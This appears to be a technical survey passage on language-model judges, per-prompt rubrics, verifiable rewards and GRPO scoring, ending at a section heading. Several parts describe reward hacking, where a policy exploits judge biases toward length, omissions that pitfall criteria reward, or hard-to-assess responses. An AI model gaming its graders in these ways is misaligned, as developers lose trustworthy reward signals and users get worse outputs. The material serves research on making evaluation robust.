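# Instance-specific rubrics and selective verifiable rewards for language-model judges

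## How language models grade, and what rubrics and verifiable rewards add

A language-model judge is a language model that grades or compares the output of other language models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, do badly on open-ended writing such as stories. But judges make mistakes, many of them systematic. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 worked extensively on two remedies. One gives the judge a rubric, a list of grading criteria, written for each individual prompt. The other bases part of the judgment on a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as matching a known answer or running a program.

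### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's input is text containing a task, one or more responses to it, and an instruction on how to grade. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) gives a small example in which the task is to generate an eight-character password. Response A is "hx3eLXPaPu" and response B is "X7#hklzy". The instruction tells the judge to choose the better or correct option and to answer with one letter. The correct answer is B, because A has ten characters.

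In pairwise judging, the judge reads two responses and picks the better one, or sometimes calls a tie. In pointwise judging, it reads one response and returns a score, for instance from 1 to 10. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang et al., 2024) lists two more formats, multiple choice and yes/no questions. Yes/no questions matter most for what follows, because a rubric criterion is usually written as one ("Is the password exactly eight characters long?").

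A judge's pairwise and pointwise results can disagree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of closely matched responses. When the models scored each response separately on a ten-point scale, the two responses in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge's scores differed significantly overall. The same judges still named winners when asked to choose, but a forced choice produces a winner whether or not there is a difference to find.

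Judges are used mainly for evaluation and training. In evaluation, their verdicts rank models on a leaderboard or show a developer whether a new version beats the old one. In training, the judge's scores serve as rewards for the model being trained, known as the policy, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A judge's error makes an evaluation result wrong, but in training the error can grow because, as *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) points out, the policy may learn to exploit the judge's biases without its responses getting any better. This is usually called reward hacking.

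The older way to supply a training reward is a reward model, typically a language model whose text output developers have replaced with a single number. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard recipe. Annotators mark the better response in many preference pairs, and training minimises −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)), where R is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the better response pulls ahead, so only the gap between two scores matters and the absolute level means nothing. Whatever the reward model has learned about quality sits in its weights, where nobody can read or edit it. A judge at least accepts written instructions. (The border is loose: Liu and colleagues count judges as a kind of reward model too, one that writes text before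 its score.)

### Where judges go wrong

The best-known fault of language-model judges is sensitivity to the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers that human experts have compared, and measured how far each judge was from choosing each position 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2, so Qwen chose the same position about 69% of the time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five newer judges, all from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the answers hardly changed their verdicts. This may not hold for long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, which is older than those five models, gave contradictory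 verdicts after a swap on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

The evidence conflicts on whether judges favor longer responses. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a response's extra length and the verdict, below 0.011 for every judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, looked at pairs that human annotators had rated as ties. When the judge named a winner anyway, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. The two studies used different judges and languages, so they are hard to compare, but both results could be true. Judges may favor the longer response only when the two don't really differ in quality.

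Judges can also give different verdicts on the same pair of responses. Yagubyan repeated each pairwise comparison 50 times and found that 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The order of the responses varied between trials, so order, rather than chance, may explain part of that figure. Closely matched pairs are the hardest to judge consistently. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports lower consistency on MT-Bench, where the most reliable judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items.

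Inconsistency between runs is the easiest of these faults to treat, by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. Yagubyan needed 11 runs, on average, to recover the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. But majority voting doesn't remove a bias that persists across runs. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest leaning towards one slot, even though both were almost perfectly consistent across runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same pattern in essay scoring, where each judge's scores were repeatable but wrong in a direction peculiar to that judge.

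Adding judges helps less than one might hope. Ba and colleagues studied the reliability of single verdicts by comparing the majority vote of panels of 5 to 17 judges with a reference label for each item.

| Benchmark | What the label records | Majority verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | whether a text contains a hallucination | 19.4% |
| LLMEval² | preferred response | 21.0% |
| MMLU | answer key of a multiple-choice exam | 23.0% |
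| Chatbot Arena | a human user's preference | 34.3% |
| LLMBar | experts' view of which response follows the instruction | 37.1% |

A verdict counted as wrong on MMLU is fairly called an error, but one counted as wrong on Chatbot Arena may not be, since a second human might well have sided with the panel. Judges can also agree and still be wrong, because those that share training data can share mistakes. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge picked the response that the human had rejected. Ba and colleagues then built a risk score that needs no labels. It combines how uncertain the panel is, how far each judge's confidence departs from what the other judges' verdicts would predict, and, where the data allow, how much the probabilities move when the order or the wording of the grading instruction changes. The score is useful for deciding which items to send to a human, though keeping only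 the half of the items with the lowest risk still left an average error of 14.7%, down from about 27%.

The panels for LLMBar and LLMEval² consisted of five open models that answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, and better judges were available. The strongest models do much better where a right answer exists. On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, Norman and colleagues measured agreement from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B up to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench, whose labels record human preference, all 21 judges, old and new, fell between 78.8% and 85.1%. Some of that ceiling must come from human disagreement. Still, the large recent gains in judging are on questions with a known right answer, while judges are most needed for questions without one.

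### Rewards that need no judge

Some training tasks do not need a judge. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training that replaces the reward model with a function that checks the response. The function compares a maths answer with the known solution, or tests whether a response obeys a checkable instruction. A response earns a fixed reward if it passes and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a set of unit tests.

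A reward alone does not say how to change the policy. Many of the experiments in this field use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024). The idea is to compare each response with others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and the policy writes three responses that end in 408, 398 and 418. A program compares them with the key, 408, and returns rewards of 1, 0 and 0. GRPO turns each reward r into an advantage:

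advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation about 0.47, so the advantages are roughly +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The update makes the first response more likely and the other two less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can change the policy. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) explains that earlier methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward, and that the group average now replaces that network. If all three responses are right, or all three wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

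The same arithmetic shows why a judge's small errors matter in training. Suppose the prompt asks for an essay, and a judge scores three equally good essays 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 because the first is a little longer. The advantages are again +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Dividing by the standard deviation has turned a 0.1-point bias into the same advantage that a correct answer received over two wrong ones. Random errors of this kind partly cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias towards length doesn't.

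So a checked answer is the better reward wherever one exists, but RLVR can't be used without an answer key. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, lists writing, dialogue, planning and style as tasks with no single correct answer, and adds that long research reports are also very hard to verify. There is no reference string to compare a report with, and although a program can confirm that it has the requested length or that its links open, these checks don't show whether the report is good.

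### Two kinds of error

In the password example, a judge might pick the ten-character response because it looks harder to guess, without considering the length. Or it might consider the length and miscount. Both verdicts are wrong, but the errors need different fixes because the judge checked the right thing only in the second case.

A rubric specifies what to check. If the criterion "exactly eight characters long" is in the prompt, the judge no longer has to think of it, but it can still produce a false positive by marking the criterion as met for a ten-character password. A verifiable signal makes the check itself reliable, because one line of code can count characters without error. However, that code only runs if somebody has first noticed that length is a requirement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly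 distinguish whether a rubric is well constructed from whether the judge applies it faithfully.

A rubric may also reduce checking errors, since a narrow yes/no question may be easier to answer than "which is better?" It doesn't remove them, though. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges compared responses on one named criterion at a time, and they tended to favour the response in the first position on every criterion, including truthfulness and safety. A rubric can also add errors of choice. Liu and colleagues warn that if a generated rubric leaves out an important requirement or includes an irrelevant one, the final reward can mislead even when the judge's written feedback reads well.

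### Two uses of verifiable reward

People use "verifiable reward" for two different setups involving a judge, and the two are easy to confuse.

In one arrangement, the developer trains the judge on pairs of responses for which the better one is already known. The judge writes a verdict on each pair and earns a reward when the verdict matches the label. GRPO compares several of the judge's verdicts on the same pair. Liu and colleagues list several reward models trained with GRPO, including DeepSeek-GRM and the Reward Reasoning Model. The responses can be essays that no program could grade, because only the verdict is checked against a label. Nothing checks the judge after training ends, so the developer is assuming that skill learned on labelled pairs carries over to unlabelled ones.

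The other arrangement replaces the judge with a program for part of the grading. For a password, the program counts the characters and the judge grades whatever the program cannot. This does not improve the judge itself, and it fails if the program tests something narrower than the actual requirement or if the checkable part is a minor part of quality. The arrangement has no established name, but "selective verifiable reward" is a fair description. The program can be used for whole tasks, for particular instructions within a prompt, or for single criteria within a rubric.

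### Early history of criteria for single prompts

Grading against written criteria comes from schools, and Chen and colleagues date its explicit use with language models to the period up to 2023. MT-Bench used one overall judgment. G-Eval, also from 2023, scored separate dimensions of quality, but used the same dimensions for every item in a given type of task.

Prometheus, an open judge model first released in 2023, took a scoring rubric as part of its input, so users could change the standard with each request. Its successor, Prometheus 2, could also compare two responses using criteria the user supplied. TICK, in 2024, used a language model to break each instruction down into a checklist of yes/no questions. Two benchmarks from the same year also included criteria specific to each prompt. WildBench drew its tasks from real users' prompts and attached a checklist to each, while BiGGen Bench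 had separate grading criteria for every test item. For HealthBench, in 2025, OpenAI had physicians write the criteria for each medical conversation. Chen and colleagues group HealthBench with TICK as rubrics in which every criterion is a minimal proposition that a response either meets or doesn't.

All of these were ways of evaluating models. From 2025 on, methods such as Rubrics as Rewards used similar lists of criteria in training. Training needs far more prompts than physicians can write criteria for, so in most of the later work a language model writes the rubric.

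## Writing a rubric for each instance

Suppose a clinic wants a note of at most 150 words that tells a patient on warfarin which painkillers to avoid. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and some common painkillers make bleeding more likely in people who take it. A rubric for this one prompt could look like this (the example is invented):

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names ibuprofen or aspirin as a painkiller to avoid | 1.0 |
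| Says when to call a doctor | 1.0 |
| Suggests asking about an alternative painkiller | 0.7 |
| Keeps to the 150-word limit | 0.7 |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 |

The prompt supplies only the topic and the word limit. The rubric writer has to supply everything else, and it is easy to make small mistakes. Because the first criterion uses "or", a note that never mentions aspirin gets full credit. No criterion penalizes a note for telling the patient to stop taking warfarin, which could be dangerous.

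A program can check the word limit, but the other four criteria need a judge. *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of generated rubrics, gives each criterion a weight and a type. The type is verifiable if a rule-based program can check the criterion and semantic if a language model has to grade it.

Researchers call a language model that writes rubrics a generator, and their methods differ mainly in what the generator reads besides the prompt.

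### From the prompt alone

The simplest generator reads only the prompt and instructions for writing criteria. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, give the instructions they used at Meta. Each criterion must be specific to the prompt, test one thing, and have a yes/no answer that a judge can give without looking anything up. If a criterion requires a response to name George Washington as the first president and say that he served two terms, the generator must split it in two. "Mentions the capital of Canada" must become "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa", so that the judge doesn't need to look up the answer. The instructions also suggest that a model should fail about half of the criteria, presumably because a criterion that every response meets can't separate good responses from bad ones.

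The Ottawa rule lets a judge grade the response even if the judge can't name the capital of Canada itself. But the generator has to get the capital right, because any mistake it makes becomes a grading rule.

The more common defect is vagueness. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) compared rubrics by human experts with rubrics that the open model Qwen3-14B wrote from the prompt alone. They shared few words, and a judge that compared their meanings found only a moderate match. Dhole concludes that models may catch a prompt's general intent but miss the fine-grained, clinical criteria. For the warfarin note, a vague criterion would be "gives accurate safety information", which is correct but leaves the judge to work out what the accurate information is.

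Vague criteria also produce ties. Dhole asked judges to tell a physician's response from a bad one using human-written criteria at several levels of detail, from five general headings to criteria written for the single prompt. The prompt-specific criteria worked best. With the coarser ones, judges often marked both responses as meeting the same criteria. But the test favored specific rubrics. Dhole produced the bad responses by telling a model to satisfy the criteria of unrelated prompts, so almost any criterion about the actual question would expose them.

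### From a reference answer

If somebody has already written a good answer, the generator can turn it into criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The generator (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) read the question and a reference answer and returned 7 to 20 items. Each item had a short title, a one-sentence description, a weight and one of four labels, and had to be self-contained, so that a reader with no medical training could apply it.

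| Label | Meaning | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | a critical fact or safety check, without which the response is invalid | 1.0 |
| Important | key reasoning, completeness or clarity | 0.7 |
| Optional | helpful style or extra depth | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | a common mistake or omission | 0.9 |

The generator also proposed a numeric weight for each item, but Gunjal and colleagues used one fixed weight per label when adding up scores. The weights in the warfarin rubric follow the same scale. The instructions allowed up to 20 items, but the average rubric had 7.5.

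One medical question gives the blood values of a 65 kg patient and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to administer in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full correction, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting too fast is risky. The generator wrote seven criteria from this answer, so a judge can grade a response without knowing how to treat acidosis. It labeled using the formula and recommending about 150 mEq as Essential, and explaining why the first dose is only partial as Important.

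With this method, the rubric inherits any errors or arbitrary choices in the reference. A response with a different starting dose fails an Essential criterion, even if some clinicians would accept that dose. The generator copied the figure of 150 into the rubric even though its instructions described the reference as ideal but "not necessarily exhaustive".

A short reference answer causes a different problem. For one chemistry question, the whole reference answer is that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The generator still produced seven criteria, so most of them must have come from the question and the generator's own knowledge. The question also asks about "immulcifiers", which isn't a word (the author probably meant "emulsifiers"). The generator copied it into an Important criterion that requires the response to explain how immulcifiers change solubility. A response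 that pointed out the error might well lose credit.

Pitfalls were the least useful of the four labels. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them and trained a policy on the remaining criteria, its score on HealthBench, the medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, stayed at 37.2%. They argue that to write a good pitfall, the generator must predict which mistakes models will make, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

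The published examples also word their pitfalls inconsistently. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so a response meets it by leaving them out. The pitfall in the boric acid rubric says the answer must not treat the acid as an ionic compound, so a response meets it by avoiding that error. Both have a weight of −1. Gunjal and colleagues state that they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one raises the score, but the bicarbonate pitfall isn't phrased that way. If items like it reached training unchanged, the policy earned reward for the omission.

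Even so, the reference seems to help. Policies trained on rubrics that o3-mini wrote without a reference scored 32.4% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, and policies trained on rubrics it wrote with one scored 35.9%. Changing the generator made a slightly smaller difference. Six models writing without a reference, from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o, led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. Physicians' own rubrics led to a score of 34.8%. Gunjal and colleagues report no error margins, so a gap of a point or so may be noise, but the rubrics written from references were at least about as good for training as the physicians' rubrics.

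### From a better and a worse response

Many prompts have no reference answer but do have a preference pair. With a pair, the generator can look for what made one response better than the other, which a single answer doesn't allow. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues used such pairs to build a collection of about 35,700 prompts with rubrics. The generator reads the prompt, both responses and the preference label, then writes two types of criteria: hard rules, which restate the prompt's explicit requirements, and principles, which describe qualities the prompt leaves unstated.

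One of their prompts asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." Both are negative sentences, so the hard rule (write the sentence in its negative form) can't distinguish them. The principle that the response should preserve the original meaning while negating it can. A generator given only the prompt could easily have missed this principle.

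A generator that is shown which response won can produce a false reason for the win, so OpenRubrics filters the rubrics. The same language model judges the pair again using the rubric, and the rubric stays in the dataset only if the verdict matches the label. This is a weak test for a single pair, since a judge guessing at random would let through half of all useless rubrics. For the science and medical prompts, reward models rather than humans chose the best and worst responses, so the filter measures agreement with another model on those prompts.

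In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that rubrics of this kind are too long. They found that most OpenRubrics samples had at least seven criteria. When they deleted a few criteria at random from the training data and retrained the reward model, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points from 95.65%. They take this as proof that some criteria are redundant, but the drop would also be small if the reward model hardly used the rubric and judged the responses directly.

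Their own method makes the generator collect evidence before it writes anything:

1. A judge picks the dimensions of quality that matter for the prompt, such as logical consistency or safety.
2. For each dimension, the judge assesses each response and has to quote both the requirement in the prompt and the passage in the response that meets or breaks it.
3. A large model reads the two sets of findings and writes a short rubric that explains the difference.
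4. A filter like the one in OpenRubrics removes rubrics that don't reproduce the label.

Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 85.8% to 79.0% without the evidence-gathering steps, so those steps appear to matter.

The worked example shows both the strength and the characteristic defect of generating a rubric by contrasting responses. The prompt asks for an executive summary of a marketing company's website. One response is a short paragraph, and the other is a long, heavily formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge preferred the long one. The generated rubric has two hard rules: the summary must not stop mid-sentence, and it must not contain headings or bullet points that the user didn't request. With these rules, the judge correctly chose the short one.

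But each rule describes a fault of the losing response. The user never ruled out headings, and the rubric doesn't require the summary to be true or to mention what the company does, so a third response could invent every fact about the company and still meet both rules. A rubric like this may be fine for deciding between the two responses that produced it, but it is a poor standard for judging other responses.

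### Splitting coarse criteria and filtering the results

A generator can also start from a rough rubric and refine it, as in Shen and colleagues' recursive rubric decomposition (RRD). RRD treats a criterion as too coarse if many different responses meet it.

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro write four sample responses each. The generator reads all eight along with the prompt and proposes a first set of criteria.
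2. A judge checks each criterion against each sample. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the generator proposes two narrower ones.
3. Filters remove a new criterion if it contradicts an existing one or largely overlaps with it (the instructions put the limit at 70% of its meaning). They also remove it if it favours responses by Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over responses by GPT-4o.
4. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

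In the warfarin example, several of the eight samples would probably name ibuprofen or aspirin. The generator might then split the first criterion into "names ibuprofen" and "names aspirin", so that a response naming only one would no longer score the same as a response naming both. On JudgeBench, splitting increased the average number of criteria per rubric from 7.4 to about 20.

The argument for having more criteria is statistical. Suppose each of m criteria votes for one of two responses. On average a vote leans towards the better response by μ, its random error has variance σ², and the errors of any two criteria have correlation ρ. The sum of the votes then has mean mμ and variance σ²[m + m(m − 1)ρ]. For errors without heavy tails, the chance that the sum points to the wrong response is at most exp(−mean² / (2 × variance)), which simplifies to:

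P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp( −mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]) )

If μ²/2σ² = 0.1 and the errors are independent (ρ = 0), going from 7 criteria to 20 lowers the bound from 0.50 to 0.14. If ρ = 0.3, the same increase lowers it only from 0.78 to 0.74, and no number of criteria can bring it below 0.72. These are upper limits rather than actual error rates, but they show why RRD has to filter criteria as well as split them. Extra criteria help only if they add information that the others lack. Each one must also favor the correct judgment on average, since the argument assumes that μ is positive for every criterion.

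The filters don't always achieve this. In one published example, the user asks for a sales email that is "as short as possible" and offers to make online shops' websites faster. The first rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on irrelevant technical detail. The final one has 30, including criteria that reward an analogy, a case study, a reference to a well-known company, an outline of the service's steps and the names of specific technologies, which is nearly the opposite of the earlier ban. Two criteria reward mentioning better search rankings. An email that met most of this rubric would be long, but the 100-word limit is gone and only one criterion, about concise language, still reflects the user's main request.

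In another example, the user says there are 10 apples today and one was eaten yesterday, then asks how many are left. For this trick question, RRD added two criteria that reward imaginative storytelling.

Shen and colleagues call this defect over-decomposition. If splitting goes too far, criteria start to follow accidental features of the sample responses instead of anything people care about. The overlap filter and the stopping rule are meant to stop this, but neither prevented it in the email rubric.

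RRD also requires many model calls. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reproduced RRD on 1,147 prompts and counted the calls. Building the rubrics took 13,981 splitting calls and 273,232 checks of a sample response against a criterion, or about 238 checks per prompt, before the judge graded any of the responses it was meant to evaluate.

### From the rubrics of similar prompts

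Dhole's own method, RubricRAG, gives the generator examples of rubrics that experts wrote for other prompts. A retrieval model turns each prompt into a vector and finds the stored prompts with the nearest vectors. The generator reads those prompts and their rubrics before it writes a new rubric. Dhole used 20 examples for HealthBench and 5 for ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 research questions. For the warfarin note, the nearest neighbours might be questions about other drugs that shouldn't be taken together, and their rubrics would show that physicians tend to include a criterion on when to seek help.

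To measure the results, Dhole compared each generated rubric with the human one in three ways:

- **Missed**: the share of human criteria with no sufficiently similar generated criterion.
- **Hallucinated**: the share of generated criteria with no sufficiently similar human criterion.
- **Redundant**: the share of pairs of generated criteria that are too similar to each other.

Suppose the warfarin rubric above is the human one, and a generator writes four criteria: names ibuprofen, names aspirin, uses plain language, and warns about alcohol. It has missed three of the five human criteria (the doctor, the alternative and the word limit), and its alcohol criterion counts as hallucinated only because the human expert didn't write it. That warning may still be sensible advice for this patient, so the measure can penalise a generator for including a useful criterion that the expert overlooked.

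Dhole reports that retrieval brought the generated rubrics closer to the human ones and made them better at separating good responses from bad. But the method needs expert rubrics for similar prompts, and without a close match, the generator may include criteria that don't apply.

### Training the generator

All of these methods can work with an off-the-shelf model, but a developer can also train a model to write rubrics, most simply by having it imitate good examples. *OpenRubrics* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its filtered rubrics. The original generator took both responses as input, but the trained one takes only the prompt, so it has to learn which qualities tend to separate responses to prompts of a given type. The generator in *CDRRM* still takes both responses as input, and it needs little training data. Average judging accuracy was 85.6% with 1,000 training examples and only 86.0% with 12,000.

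Imitation trains a generator to write what its teacher would have written, whether or not that helps a judge. Reinforcement learning can reward something other than matching the teacher. Dhole also tried GRPO, with a reward based mostly on similarity to the human rubric, plus smaller terms for format, variety and length. This reward requires human rubrics, whereas Rubric-ARM, the method in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), needs only preference pairs.

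Rubric-ARM trains two copies of Qwen3-8B, one as the generator and one as the judge. The generator reads a prompt and writes a rubric. The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and two responses, and picks a winner. The generator receives a reward of 1 if the winner matches the preference label and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues call the rubric a latent action, meaning a hidden intermediate step that is evaluated only through the judge's verdict.

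The judge needs training too, but training it at the same time as the rubric generator makes both harder to train. Suppose a rubric about tone leads the current judge to the right verdict 70% of the time, and a rubric about drug names only 60%, because the judge is bad at recognising drug names. The generator learns to write about tone. Meanwhile, the judge gets better at drug names, and that rubric would now lead to the right verdict 80% of the time, but the generator has learned from the judge's earlier performance. The judge also has difficulty because the rubrics it is learning to apply keep changing.

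Rubric-ARM therefore updates the rubric generator and the judge one at a time. Both models begin by imitating existing rubrics and verdicts. Then the generator stays fixed and writes one rubric for each training pair, and the judge trains on those stored rubrics. The judge's reward is 1 for the right verdict, plus a bonus for going through every criterion and explaining its decision. Next the judge stays fixed and the generator trains. Each round uses a fresh part of the data.

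Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for starting with the judge. Let p be the probability that the judge's verdict is right under a given rubric, and let u be the gradient of the log-probability of the model's output, the direction in which training would push the model. With the rubric fixed, the variance of the judge's update is p(1 − p)‖u_judge‖², which reflects only the chance that a given verdict is right or wrong. The variance of the generator's update has a similar term, averaged over rubrics, plus a second term, Var(p · u_generator), because some rubrics are more likely than others to lead to a right verdict. The generator's updates are therefore noisier, provided that its gradients aren't much smaller than the judge's, so it makes sense to have a competent judge in place before relying on them.

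An experiment supports this order. When Xu and colleagues updated the generator first, average accuracy over ten tests fell from 74.8% to 72.4%, and accuracy on a test of precise instruction following fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. However, both versions alternate, and the experiment doesn't include a run that updates both models at once. The case for alternating therefore rests on the moving-target argument, which is plausible but not tested by this experiment.

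In one example, the user describes the suffering that wars cause and then asks whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. Two trained judges other than Rubric-ARM failed on this prompt. One reached no decision, and the other preferred a response about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's trained generator wrote six criteria from the prompt alone. The first was a hard rule that the response must directly address whether a thumb war is violent, and this rule decided the comparison.

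The weakness of this reward is that any rubric that leads to the right label earns it. The generator never reads the responses, so it can't describe the particular winner, but it can learn patterns that hold across the dataset. If the annotators usually preferred longer responses, a criterion such as "covers the topic in depth" would earn reward on many prompts, including ones like the warfarin note, where the user wants something short.

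### Repairing and selecting criteria

RubricArmor revises a finished rubric adversarially, which generally means looking for a bad response that would score well and changing the criteria until it no longer does. With the warfarin rubric, this search might find a short, clear note that names ibuprofen, says when to call a doctor, and suggests asking about an alternative, but also tells the patient to stop taking warfarin. The note meets all five criteria. Adding a sixth, "does not tell the patient to stop taking warfarin", fixes the problem. This pitfall criterion comes from an actual failure, so the generator doesn't have to guess what might go wrong.

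Rubricon tests a criterion by checking whether stronger models pass it more often than weaker ones. If weaker models do better, the criterion may be rewarding something other than quality. This test needs no human labels. RRD has a filter that applies the same idea to one pair of models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

The filter relies on stronger models being better at whatever the criterion measures, and Shen and colleagues warn that they may not be. People may want caution, brevity, honesty about uncertainty or a refusal, and stronger models don't necessarily provide more of these. For example, the word limit on the warfarin note could fail the filter if stronger models tend to write more, even though the user stated the limit outright. Shen and colleagues recommend switching the filter off in such areas, or comparing several strong models and exempting criteria where the ranking is known to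 reverse. A criterion taken directly from the prompt shouldn't have to pass the filter.

### Before or after seeing responses

Whether the generator should read responses before it writes the rubric depends partly on what the rubric is for. A rubric written from the prompt alone can grade any response to that prompt, including responses from future models, and the generator can't tailor it to favour a particular response. The drawback is the vagueness described above.

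Shen and colleagues compared rubrics written from the prompt alone with rubrics written after reading sample responses, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges on JudgeBench and on a large set of human preferences. The rubrics written after reading responses gave higher accuracy in all four combinations of judge and dataset, by between 9 and 24 percentage points. This is strong evidence that reading responses improves a rubric, but much weaker evidence for using the rubric, because the judge did better without one in three of the four combinations.

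RRD's accuracy on JudgeBench also depends on which models write the sample responses. It was 62.3% when GPT-4o wrote all of them, 73.3% when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote half, and 60.3% when the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B replaced Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that strong responses reveal when a criterion is too coarse, since several of them will meet it. Weak responses fail even coarse criteria, so the generator is less likely to refine those criteria.

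RRD reads sample responses, while the generator in *CDRRM* reads the two responses that the judge is about to compare. When the generator is in use, it has no label showing which response is better. To write criteria that separate the two, it must in effect choose one, and the rubric may then be little more than a justification for that choice. The judge's verdict will look well reasoned even when the generator chose the wrong response.

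Training adds a further problem, because the policy's responses change. Suppose all eight samples of the warfarin note mention when to call a doctor. By RRD's logic that criterion is too coarse, and it may disappear during refinement, as the 100-word limit did in the email rubric. The policy could then drop the advice later in training if leaving it out made room for something that still earned reward. A criterion that every current response meets can't help rank them, but it may still be needed to keep later responses from getting worse. Some methods for research tasks rewrite the rubric as responses change during training. A simpler precaution is to lock the criteria that come from the prompt or an expert, so that the generator can add criteria after it has read some responses but can't remove the locked ones.

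## Turning criteria into a score

A judge that works through a rubric produces a list of verdicts, but a training algorithm or a leaderboard needs one number. The usual rule is:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. A verifiable reward is the special case in which there is only one criterion and a program, rather than a judge, checks it.

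Here is the rule applied to two responses to the warfarin prompt. Note A covers everything except which painkillers to avoid. Note B names them, but doesn't suggest asking about an alternative and contains some jargon.

| Criterion | Weight | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names ibuprofen or aspirin as a painkiller to avoid | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Says when to call a doctor | 1.0 | met | met |
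| Suggests asking about an alternative painkiller | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Keeps to the 150-word limit | 0.7 | met | met |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | met | not met |
| **Score** | 3.7 | 2.7/3.7 = 0.73 | 2.7/3.7 = 0.73 |

The scores are equal, although note A leaves out the one thing the clinic asked for.

A rubric can account for faults in two ways. Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfall criteria positively, so a response earns credit for avoiding the fault. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, instead allows negative weights, so a fault subtracts from the sum. The framework divides the sum by the total of the positive weights only, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1.

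Suppose a sixth criterion, with a weight of 2, covers the fault of telling the patient to stop taking warfarin. A note that says only "Please ask your pharmacist" meets the word limit and uses plain language. If the fault subtracts 2 points, the note scores 1.0/3.7 = 0.27. If avoiding the fault adds 2 points, it scores 3.0/5.7 = 0.53, and 2 of its 3 points come from avoiding the fault. The difference matters if someone reads the score as a grade. It makes almost no difference in GRPO, because for any one prompt the second score is a fixed multiple of the first plus a constant, and both disappear when GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. The exception is when negative scores are cut off at 0, which gives a bad note and a much worse one the same score.

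Autorubric also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. In most of Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, such a criterion drops out of both sums. If the judge couldn't decide whether note B uses plain language, B would score 2.7/3.4 = 0.79, which is more than it gets for failing the criterion. A policy could exploit this by writing responses that are hard to assess, so it seems safer to count these verdicts as failures during training. Autorubric has an option for this.

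The alternative is implicit aggregation, which produced the better policies in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. The judge reads the response and the whole rubric, with labels such as Essential and Optional, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numeric weights, and a good judge can rate note A as nearly useless because it omits the names of the painkillers. But the rating doesn't show which criteria the response failed or how much each one counted. The judge's usual biases can also return, because it is again making one overall judgment.

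### A gate for essential criteria

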